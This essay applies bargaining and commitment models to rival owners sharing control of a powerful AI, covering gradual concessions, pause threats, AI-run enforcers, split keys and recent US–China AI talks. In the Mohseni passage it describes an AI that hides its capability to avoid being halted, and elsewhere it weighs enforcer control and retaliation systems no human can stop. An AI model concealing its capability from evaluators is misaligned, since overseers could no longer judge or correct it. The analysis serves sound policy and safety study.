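Compte and Jehiel (1995), in *On the Role of Arbitration in Negotiations*, derive a limit on the size of each concession when two parties take turns conceding parts of a pie worth 1. Either can call an arbitrator at any time, who lets each side keep what the other has already conceded and splits the rest equally. Arbitration costs each side c. If B calls the arbitrator at the start, it gets ½ − c. If B first concedes an amount C, A can call the arbitrator and get C plus half of the remainder, less c, or ½ + C/2 − c. B is then left with at most ½ − C/2 + c. This is less than B could have had at the start if C is greater than 4c, so no sensible concession is larger than 4c.

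The result closely resembles Powell's condition. B's concession adds C/2 to what A can secure, and arbitration would waste 2c, the bargaining surplus. *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) shows more generally that concessions must be gradual when they improve the other side's outside option and using that option is wasteful.

If c is 0.05, no concession can exceed 20% of the pie, so dividing all of it takes at least five concessions. The parties in the 1995 model can't enjoy their shares until they finish, so delay makes those shares worth less to them. With a discount factor of 0.95, both would rather call the arbitrator at once than make the concessions one by one. Cheaper arbitration can therefore slow negotiation or end it altogether. If arbitration were extremely expensive, two concessions of about half the pie each would be enough to divide it.

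The owners of a shared AI receive its output while they negotiate, so they lose less by transferring control slowly. But if A could seize the AI with little damage, only tiny steps are safe, and these may be too slow for a transfer that has to happen quickly, say before a large training run.

### Streams of payments and small threats

A single large payment can't buy peace if the recipient can take the money and attack anyway. In Schwarz and Sonin's *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2004), a weaker country instead pays a potential aggressor continuously, and the aggressor doesn't attack because that would end the payments.

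This can work even if the payments make the aggressor stronger. In one example, a war would bring the aggressor an income of 1 if it had received no payments, and more as the payments grew, but always less than 2. The payments rise over time but level off at about 1.62, the point at which a war would bring the aggressor only as much as it already receives.

Their result assumes that each unit of money is worth the same to a country no matter how much it has. They also give an example with no peaceful outcome, in which losses hurt more the larger they get and a war would always bring the aggressor 2 more than it currently receives. The payments would have to rise by about 0.67 per period to keep the aggressor from attacking. By their formulas, each rise nearly doubles the harm to the weaker country, while discounting at 0.9 reduces the weight of that harm by only a tenth. The weaker country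 therefore prefers to fight at the start.

In Fearon's model, B can lose at most its share of the AI. But if a dominant A could use the AI to threaten B's other interests, B's losses might have no such limit, and B could then refuse even a very slow series of concessions.

Schwarz and Sonin also explain that a threat to cause a little harm, or to take a small risk of war, is much more believable than a threat to start a war that would hurt both sides. If such a war is someone's only threat, the other side can ignore it. Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London, held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. The king didn't take the threat to publish them all seriously, because doing so would have ruined d'Eon too. D'Eon then published a few extracts and hints, and France paid.

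B could use the same approach to defend its share of the AI. Suppose the agreement gives B 40% of the output, and A starts taking 61% instead of 60%. Shutting down the AI for good over one percentage point would be absurd. But if B can pause the AI for a week, A loses about 1.2% of a year's output from each pause, slightly more than it gains from a year of cheating. B loses about 0.7%, less than the one point a year it could win back. Pausing the AI once in each year that A cheats would make the cheating unprofitable.

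But the same power lets B demand more than it agreed to, and A can do this too if it has a pause button. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, a blackmailer can use small threats to extract nearly everything the victim would lose in a war. The owners could reduce this danger by allowing a pause only after an inspector finds a breach, though they would then have to agree on the inspector.

### Growing in step

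Forethought applies similar reasoning to the United States and China in its March 2026 discussion of early agreements. The two countries would keep roughly the balance they first agreed on as they grew, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast or tried to grab more. Forethought gives three conditions for this to last: each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough, no single defection can be decisive, and both sides must be patient enough to value future cooperation.

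Patience makes B more likely to fight in the earlier models, but here it supports the agreement, though only if no single step is decisive. Suppose A could gain half a year's output by cheating once, but would lose a tenth of a year's output every year afterwards because B stopped cooperating. A keeps the agreement if δ is above about 0.83, so patience helps. But if cheating once would let A take the whole AI, B could never punish it, and a more patient A would have more reason to cheat because it would value the AI's future output more.

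Whether a step is decisive depends on how easily each side could disable the other's systems. Forethought points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both remain vulnerable. The owners of a shared AI might similarly agree to limit how well they protect their data centers, so that each side's kill switch would still work against the other. But this would also make the AI easier to sabotage, including by outsiders.

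Forethought doubts that balanced growth would be stable enough, because a country might secretly build up the technology it needed to break away. The arms treaties it cites relied on satellites and inspections, and missile silos are much easier to count than improvements to an algorithm. Two owners of one AI are better placed than two countries because both can inspect the shared system, but each would still have to watch what the other was building outside it. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not, partly because AI systems might help enforce it.

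It also suggests *renegotiating in stages*. A first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. A shorter deal limits the damage if the parties misjudge what they want. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth.

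But whoever is stronger when the deal expires will get better terms in the next one, so a temporary deal provides less insurance against falling behind. Forethought also warns that both sides may race for a strong position as the expiry date approaches, which could cause the original deal to collapse. In the running example, control of the AI's future output is worth ten years of output, so each percentage point added to a side's odds just before expiry is worth about a tenth of a year's output. Both sides might spend nearly that much on gains that cancel out.

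Pitchford and Snyder's model suggests a partial answer, though they don't discuss treaties. An agreement with a 10% chance of ending each year lasts ten years on average but has no known last year. The owners could also let a tenth of the terms expire each year, so that no single date would justify a rush to gain strength. Neither arrangement would stop A from steadily building strength for all the later negotiations.

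### A pact that depends on the gap

The sides will find it hard to grow at the same pace if one of them does all the research. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which a leader shares knowledge with a laggard, and the laggard stops trying to overtake the leader.

In each period, each side chooses whether to do research, which costs 1 and may produce a discovery. After an unknown number of discoveries, one side reaches a transformative AI, which benefits it in every later period and harms the other. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Under the pact, only the leader does research, and whenever it makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, they race.

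Each side's willingness to keep the pact depends on how many discoveries separate them. In one example, ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable, and the loss per period from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it. If the leader is one discovery ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the leader is three ahead, the leader prefers to stop sharing because it has little to fear. The pact holds only when the leader is two ahead.

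When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing to a quarter of this, the pact fails at every gap because the leader has less to fear from a race, even a close one. The pattern also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind doesn't race, with or without a pact. If they are worth a great deal, no gap is large enough to prevent a race.

Paying the laggard is often less reliable than sharing knowledge. While the laggard takes payments and does no research, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard expects this and would start racing just before that point, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the deal can fail from the start. Cash works better when discoveries are rare, and in some cases it works where sharing doesn't. But it leaves the laggard weaker,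 while shared knowledge preserves the threat that gives the leader a reason to keep paying.

The pact can survive imperfect monitoring, though for fewer parameter values than with full information. This holds in two extensions of the model, one where the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research and one where the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery.

Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The comparison is suggestive, but security guarantees also helped limit the spread of weapons, and some studies Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian help became more likely to pursue them. Sharing knowledge about AI could have the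 same drawback.

The model implies that B should receive knowledge of how a shared AI works, as well as income. If B's engineers never learn this, B's threat to leave gets weaker every year, and A has less and less reason to honor the agreement.

### Four terms for a shared AI

None of these models covers the voting rules of a jointly owned AI, so the following calculations extend them.

*Graduated thresholds* would replace the single threshold of a bare majority. In the retraining example, B fought because any share above one half gave A the right to approve retraining and raised A's odds from 65% to 90%. Suppose the owners divide that right into ten parts. The first might let A adjust how the AI handles one kind of task, and the last would let A retrain the whole system. A gains the first part at 52.5% of the influence, the second at 55%, and so on up to 75%, and each part raises A's odds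 by 2.5 points.

If A asks for one part in the first year, B gets 47.5% of that year's output, and a fight a year later would be worth 2.25 to B. Accepting is therefore worth 0.475 + 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.5 to B, the same as fighting now. The same is true of every later part, so A and B never fight.

The thresholds remove the jump at one half only if the parts are of similar value. If the first nine are trivial and the tenth lets A change whose side the AI takes, the jump moves to the tenth. Raising a single threshold from one half to two-thirds also only moves the jump. One training run can change everything about a model at once, so the owners would need some technical way to ensure that approval to change one part doesn't allow changes to the others.

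*A limit on each revision* stops A from crossing several thresholds in one deal. Ideally, the owners would limit the change in the odds rather than the change in shares, because even a revision from 49.9% to 50.1% can transfer an important right. But the odds are much harder to measure, so in practice the owners might list the most dangerous rights and allow only one to change hands per year.

A strict limit on transfers can cause a fight. In the flat case from Fearon's model (b = 0.5), when A has 90% of the influence, B has a 30% chance of winning a fight, so A has to give back almost two points in the first year to keep the peace. If the agreement allows only one point a year, B can expect at most about 1.9 from it, even if A concedes every year until A's share reaches 70%. B fights because a fight is worth 2. The limit should be looser for concessions that bring the shares closer to each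 side's chance of winning.

If the owners can jointly waive the limit, A can threaten a breakdown unless B agrees to waive it. The limit helps more if it is built into the custody of the access keys, for example if the keyholders can replace only one key a year.

*Frequent revisions* prevent an advantage from building up for a year before B can respond. But they don't divide anything that A can use immediately, and each revision has fixed costs, such as inspections and legal work. They also require smaller thresholds, because B will concede much less for a month of peace than for a year. If A makes all the offers, monthly revisions would require the owners to divide the retraining right into more than 100 parts, which seems hopeless. The owners would do better to meet monthly about access and research, and to change the important rights once a year.

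*Reversible access* lets A use the AI through an interface that B can close. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) find that when neither side can ever reduce its level of cooperation, the best arrangement raises it gradually, because each side can punish the other only by refusing to cooperate further. If B can also withdraw access it has already given, it can punish A more severely and so can risk granting more at once.

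Suppose private use of the AI would raise A's chance of winning a fight from 65% to 90%, but only while A had access. If B can cut A off before A can exploit the advantage, A's chance stays at 65% even after B grants access. If cutting A off takes a month, A has a month to act at 90%. B also can't take back any research A has already done.

Stafford and Trager mention access through an interface as another way to compensate a laggard without sharing the underlying knowledge. Like cash, this access wouldn't help the laggard keep up. It is also reversible, so if A controls the interface and B has stopped developing its own AI, A can withdraw B's access once B has no alternative.

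None of the four terms can divide the copying of the model weights into small steps. If A received the weights in installments, it would have almost nothing useful until the last part arrived, and then it would have a complete AI. Access keys that work only in combination have the same problem, because the last one needed unlocks everything. It is probably safest to decide who may hold a complete copy before the sharing begins, while both sides can still refuse.

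### A minimum that B can defend

Small steps may prevent a fight but still let A eliminate B. With the ten thresholds, after ten years A has 75% of the influence and a 90% chance of winning a fight. Fighting is then worth nothing to B, so A can take everything in the eleventh year. At the start, B's prospects are worth 2.5, no more than if it had fought. A's are worth 7.5, compared with 5.5 if they had fought, so A gets the whole benefit of keeping the peace.

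The objection is correct about small steps on their own. Peace is still valuable if a breakdown would harm other people or lead to an arms race, but B has no reason to be grateful for it.

A guaranteed minimum share could stop the decline, but writing it into the agreement isn't enough, because B must also be willing to defend it. With the running example's numbers and A making all the offers, B will defend a share only if its chance of winning is at least ten percentage points higher than that share. For a 20% minimum, B needs at least a 30% chance of winning.

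In the retraining example, B starts with a 35% chance, so it can defend 25% of the influence. A promise of 30% would fail even if A gained no part of the retraining right. Each part that B gives up lowers the share it can defend by 2.5 points, so if B wants a lasting 20%, it can give up at most two of the ten parts.

B must also keep up its chance of winning as the AI improves. A fixed number of chips, or engineers who understood the system five years ago, may soon be of little use in a dispute. So B's guarantee would have to include a growing share of computing power and up-to-date knowledge, much as Stafford and Trager's leader passes on an older discovery for each new one. A will agree to this only if B doesn't become strong enough to do better by leaving.

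A real veto would stop A from outvoting B to reduce B's share. But A could still make B choose between signing and a breakdown, so the veto protects B only to the extent that A can't run the AI without B, or that B would be better off refusing than signing.

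## Using the AI itself to bind the parties

Some parts of a shared AI can't be handed over in safe steps. A partial copy of the model is of little use, and a single training run can decide which side the next system serves. B should give up a stake like this only if something will hold A to its promises afterwards, and no court can do that between great powers. Forethought's March 2026 discussion of early agreements suggests that advanced AI could make such promises binding. Each country could build AI systems that hold it to the terms, the two could build an enforcer together, or they could merge some of their functions, including AI development.

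### Systems that punish their own builder

In the two-round example, B fights because A can't credibly promise to leave B more than $10 million next year. B would have no reason to fight if it could count on $20 million, because $100 million now and $20 million later add up to the $120 million it expects from fighting. If A promised $20 million, it could gain $10 million next year by breaking the promise. But A could install an AI system this year that would destroy $15 million of A's own property if A broke the promise. A would then keep the promise, and B, expecting this, wouldn't fight.

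Forethought proposes AI-controlled systems that would damage their own country's assets after a breach. A country could also authorize AI systems to retaliate against the other side's breaches, even when retaliation would no longer do any good. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", designed to launch a nuclear strike after an attack had killed the country's leaders, worked on the same principle. An AI could instead match its response to the size of the breach.

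Retaliation devices are dangerous if the owners install them before they agree on terms. If A's system shuts down the shared AI whenever A gets less than 60%, and B's does so whenever B gets less than 50%, a shutdown is certain.

The penalty also has to exceed what a party would gain by breaking the agreement. In the retraining example, both owners would prefer a permanent 60–40 split to a fight, but a year later A could take everything. That would raise the value of A's share from six years' output to ten, so the penalty would have to exceed four years' output. A penalty set as a fraction of A's assets would keep pace with the AI's growth better than a fixed sum.

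Forethought accepts that, even with these devices, each side still has trouble observing what the other is doing. A's system may be designed to detect every breach, but B will find it hard to confirm this.

### An enforcer that both sides build

The United States and China could instead build an impartial military, run by AI systems, that would enforce the deal and be strong enough to deter either country from breaking it. Such a world police force has never been feasible because the political incentive to capture it would be too strong. Forethought thinks an AI enforcer could avoid this problem, because the two countries would design its motivations together and could, in principle, make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

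Calling this "easy" seems optimistic. Patell and Guest point out that a rival has to believe both that the AI systems it knows about have the promised limits and that the country has no others. The technology for checking known systems is immature, and ruling out secret ones might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Developers also can't yet reliably make an AI refuse certain requests. Anyone with the model weights can cheaply train the refusals away, so an inspection on the enforcer's first day would not be enough.

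The enforcer must also be strong enough to defeat A's own forces, or A can ignore it. But then whoever gains control of the enforcer can defeat both A and B.

### One laboratory for two rivals

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the joint lab so that it could hire the best researchers and acquire the world's largest stock of computing power. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would also split *inference compute*, the computing power that runs trained models, roughly equally, because even a country with the best model could run 10,000 times fewer copies than its rival if it had 10,000 times less computing power.

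The argument for a joint lab starts from the fact that one country's use of a model takes nothing away from another's. A leader can therefore let its rival catch up while giving up almost nothing, which isn't true of missiles. A promise to share wouldn't be enough, because a country could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. The joint lab is meant to solve this by staying ahead of everyone else, so that access to its models guarantees access to the most advanced ones.

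In terms of the earlier models, the proposal replaces an indivisible stake with a divisible one. Both sides have the whole model, and they still have to bargain mostly over chips, which they can reallocate in small amounts. This is an advantage, and it also spares them from arguing about how to weight their goals.

The secret model is still a problem, though, because each country could take everything the joint lab discovers and improve on it in private. A secret project would only have to add something to the lab's work, not match it. Concentrating the best researchers and most of the chips in one place would make this harder, but each side would still have to check that the other was contributing its best.

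Halting frontier AI development would avoid the need to share anything. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while keeping today's safe applications available. Goldstein and Salib consider disarmament a nonstarter for AI because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines and wealth, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools. The disagreement is largely about how dangerous the next systems would be. Either way, the countries would have to verify that nobody is running a secret project, since one would defeat either a halt or a joint lab.

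| Arrangement | What B has to check | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that bind their own builder | A's system would detect a breach and impose the penalty | A, which built it and houses it |
| Jointly built enforcer | It follows only the agreed terms, and A can't defeat it | Anyone able to retrain, replace or overpower it |
| Joint laboratory | A has no better model elsewhere and no more chips than agreed | Either side, by leaving with the model and its own researchers |

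### Who controls the enforcer?

Suppose A and B build an enforcer to protect a 60–40 split, and whoever has a majority of the influence can change its instructions. A has 60%, so it can rewrite them and take everything. B expects this and refuses the deal for the same reason it refused to give up the retraining right. The parties still have to bargain over control, and the most important stake is now the right to retrain the enforcer. Adding a second enforcer to guard the first would raise the same problem, because somebody would have to control the second.

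Mohseni's point about laws that protect a weak party also applies here. Once humans have lost their leverage over AI, only another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself can enforce such a law. If the enforcer is another AI, it matters whether that AI cares about humans. A constraint inside the AI itself is a form of alignment.

An enforcer that nobody can ever change would need a guarantee that passes from each generation of AI to the next, because AI systems already help to develop their successors. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which a system helps to build a successor only if the successor has the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely hard to achieve, and risky. Developers may need to modify an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and a method for making good principles permanent would work equally well for bad ones.

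Still, the bargain over the enforcer is easier in one respect than the bargain over the AI's output. The owners have to divide the output every year, but they can leave the enforcer's instructions unchanged for a decade and lose nothing, as long as the instructions still work. B therefore needs only the power to block changes to them.

### Keys that work only together

A and B can both have that power if they split custody, so that any change to the enforcer needs both owners' keys. This could make B much better off. In the retraining example with a veto but no enforcer, A could demand 75% of the output because B's only alternative was a breakdown. With an enforcer that keeps applying the old terms, B can refuse and still receive its 40%. If A has a 65% chance of winning a fight, fighting is worth 5.5 to A and the existing split is worth 6. A would gain by fighting only if its chance of winning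 rose above 70%, and a strong enforcer would make that less likely.

Requiring everyone's consent can cause deadlock. Suppose a fault in the enforcer wastes a tenth of the AI's output. At a 60–40 split, repairing it is worth 0.6 years' output to A in the long run and 0.4 to B. Both want the repair, but either can withhold its key until the other pays for it, and the fault remains while they argue.

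If every owner must approve a repair, deadlock becomes more likely with more owners. If each has an independent 5% chance of refusing any given repair, two owners approve 90% of repairs and nine owners approve only 63%. If any six of the nine are enough, as in Forethought's draft treaty for unlocking the model, nearly all repairs pass, but those six could also turn the enforcer against the other three. In general, if k of n owners must agree, any k can capture the enforcer and any n − k + 1 can block a change, so raising k makes capture harder and blocking easier.

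Emergencies are the hardest case. If the enforcer mistakes an accident for a breach, the owners may have minutes to stop the enforcer. But if either owner can pause it alone, A can do so just before attacking. If a pause needs both owners' keys, an owner that benefits from the mistake can refuse to use its key.

The owners can at least choose what happens when they disagree. Patell and Guest use the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent for automatic penalties. Under that deal, any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A deadlock would therefore lead to the penalty instead of preventing it. A similar rule for a shared AI might let either owner pause the enforcer for a day while the penalties for an attack stay in force. But automatic penalties are hard to stop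 after a false alarm, and a rival might fake the evidence that triggers them.

Split keys also do nothing to stop A from training another AI that could defeat the enforcer.

### Agreeing while B can still say no

B's key gives B leverage only as long as A can't get a substitute for what the key unlocks. The suppliers in Mohseni's model likewise lose their leverage when they compete, but they can avoid undercutting each other by controlling an input jointly. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small elite that controls what the AI depends on stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI cares about nobody. To do the same, everyone else needs a high degree of care from the AI much sooner. If nine owners share an AI, those that contribute only electricity or data center sites would therefore do well to negotiate as a bloc.

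A binding promise would prevent the wasteful halts in Mohseni's two-period model. But it has to bind a party that may become clever enough to get around it, and its terms depend on who has the bargaining power when the parties write it. Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt the transition.

In the retraining example, B can insist on a device that guarantees it a quarter of the output, but only until A gets the retraining right. A year later, B would be too weak to insist on any guarantee.

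A plan by B to halt the project only if A becomes too strong can fail because A may hide its strength. Mohseni shows that an AI that expects humans to halt it for being highly capable will hide its capability if the loss from hiding is less than (1 − η)V, where η is the chance that an evaluation detects the concealment and V is the value of continuing. The result assumes that highly capable AIs aren't too common. Suppose the same holds for A, continuing is worth four years' output to it, and B's inspectors would detect concealment 40% of the time. A then hides its strength if it has to give up less than 2.4 years' output to do so. Even an owner with good intentions has this incentive, so concealment alone doesn't prove bad faith.

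Good treatment today doesn't necessarily make B more willing to continue, either. In another of Mohseni's examples, a moderately aligned AI causes more wasteful halts than an unaligned one, because humans get better terms from it in the first period and so have more to preserve by halting. Only nearly perfect alignment removes the problem.

Although Mohseni's model concerns humanity bargaining with AI, the paper provides a link to bargaining between owners: if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and "alignment" means how much those people care about everyone else. The advice to commit early carries over well, since it requires only that one side is getting stronger and can't bind itself. Other parts carry over less well:

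- Halting in the model freezes the situation. B may be able to stop work on the shared AI, but A could continue elsewhere.
- B can use AI advisers too, so A may not outthink B in the way that a highly capable AI might outthink humans.
- Mohseni's conclusion that alignment must become nearly perfect as AI improves assumes that the AI's appetite for resources has no limit. A government or company might be satisfied with less.

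### Can a leader promise restraint?

If A is already far ahead, B may have too little leverage to insist on a binding device, but A may still want to reassure B. Patell and Guest consider this problem for a United States whose AI could threaten other countries' survival. In their model, the American government is either aggressive, meaning it would gain from exploiting its advantage, or restrained, meaning it wouldn't. A rival has to decide whether to start a preventive war without knowing which kind it faces.

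Suppose an aggressive government would gain 10 from exploiting the advantage. If it spent 3 on reassurance now, it could not recover that money whatever it did later. Exploitation would leave it with 7 and restraint with −3, so it would still exploit the advantage. Other parties also couldn't infer its intentions from the spending, because an aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war and is therefore at least as willing to pay. Costs that fall due later fail for the same reason if the government must pay them whatever it does.

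A penalty that applies only after a broken promise can work if it is larger than the gain from exploitation. With a penalty of 3, exploitation is still worth 7, compared with 0 for restraint. With a penalty of 12, exploitation is worth −2, so even an aggressive government holds back. Both kinds of government would make this promise, so the rival still can't tell them apart, but it doesn't need to because both would keep the promise.

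Reputation probably can't provide a penalty this large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country has less to fear from other countries' disapproval. Patell and Guest therefore consider stronger measures, which they describe as speculative. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. But if AI made the United States vastly richer, the chips might be worth little to it, and it might try to take them back by force. The weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and nobody could trick their sensors. A simpler limit, such as making a weapon unable to operate inside certain borders, would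 be easier to check.

Patell and Guest's hope of reassuring rivals depends on those rivals being uncertain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. It may also expect to catch up, in which case US restraint only has to last until then. Several partial measures together might keep such a rival from starting a war. Without such doubts, making restraint credible would take major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs.

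For a shared AI, the most useful of these measures is probably to keep some of A's chips where B could disable them. B could then impose the penalty itself, but could also use this power to threaten A.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No rival states appear to share control of a frontier AI, and the talks between the United States and China in autumn 2026 were about much more modest measures. On September 8, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026). This is a commitment problem if both countries would prefer a mutual pause to a race, but an enforcer would not help if either would rather race.

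The two countries held their first AI dialogue that month, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After Trump met President Xi in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

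Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent described plans to share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods may matter more than the incident channel for any future joint enforcer, because both owners would need tests they trusted. The Joint Verification Experiment is a Cold War precedent. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping arms control agreements progress. But shared tests apply only to the models each country chooses to show.

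At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Taken literally, the agreement would rule out the retaliation systems that Forethought describes, which deter a breach because no human can call them off.
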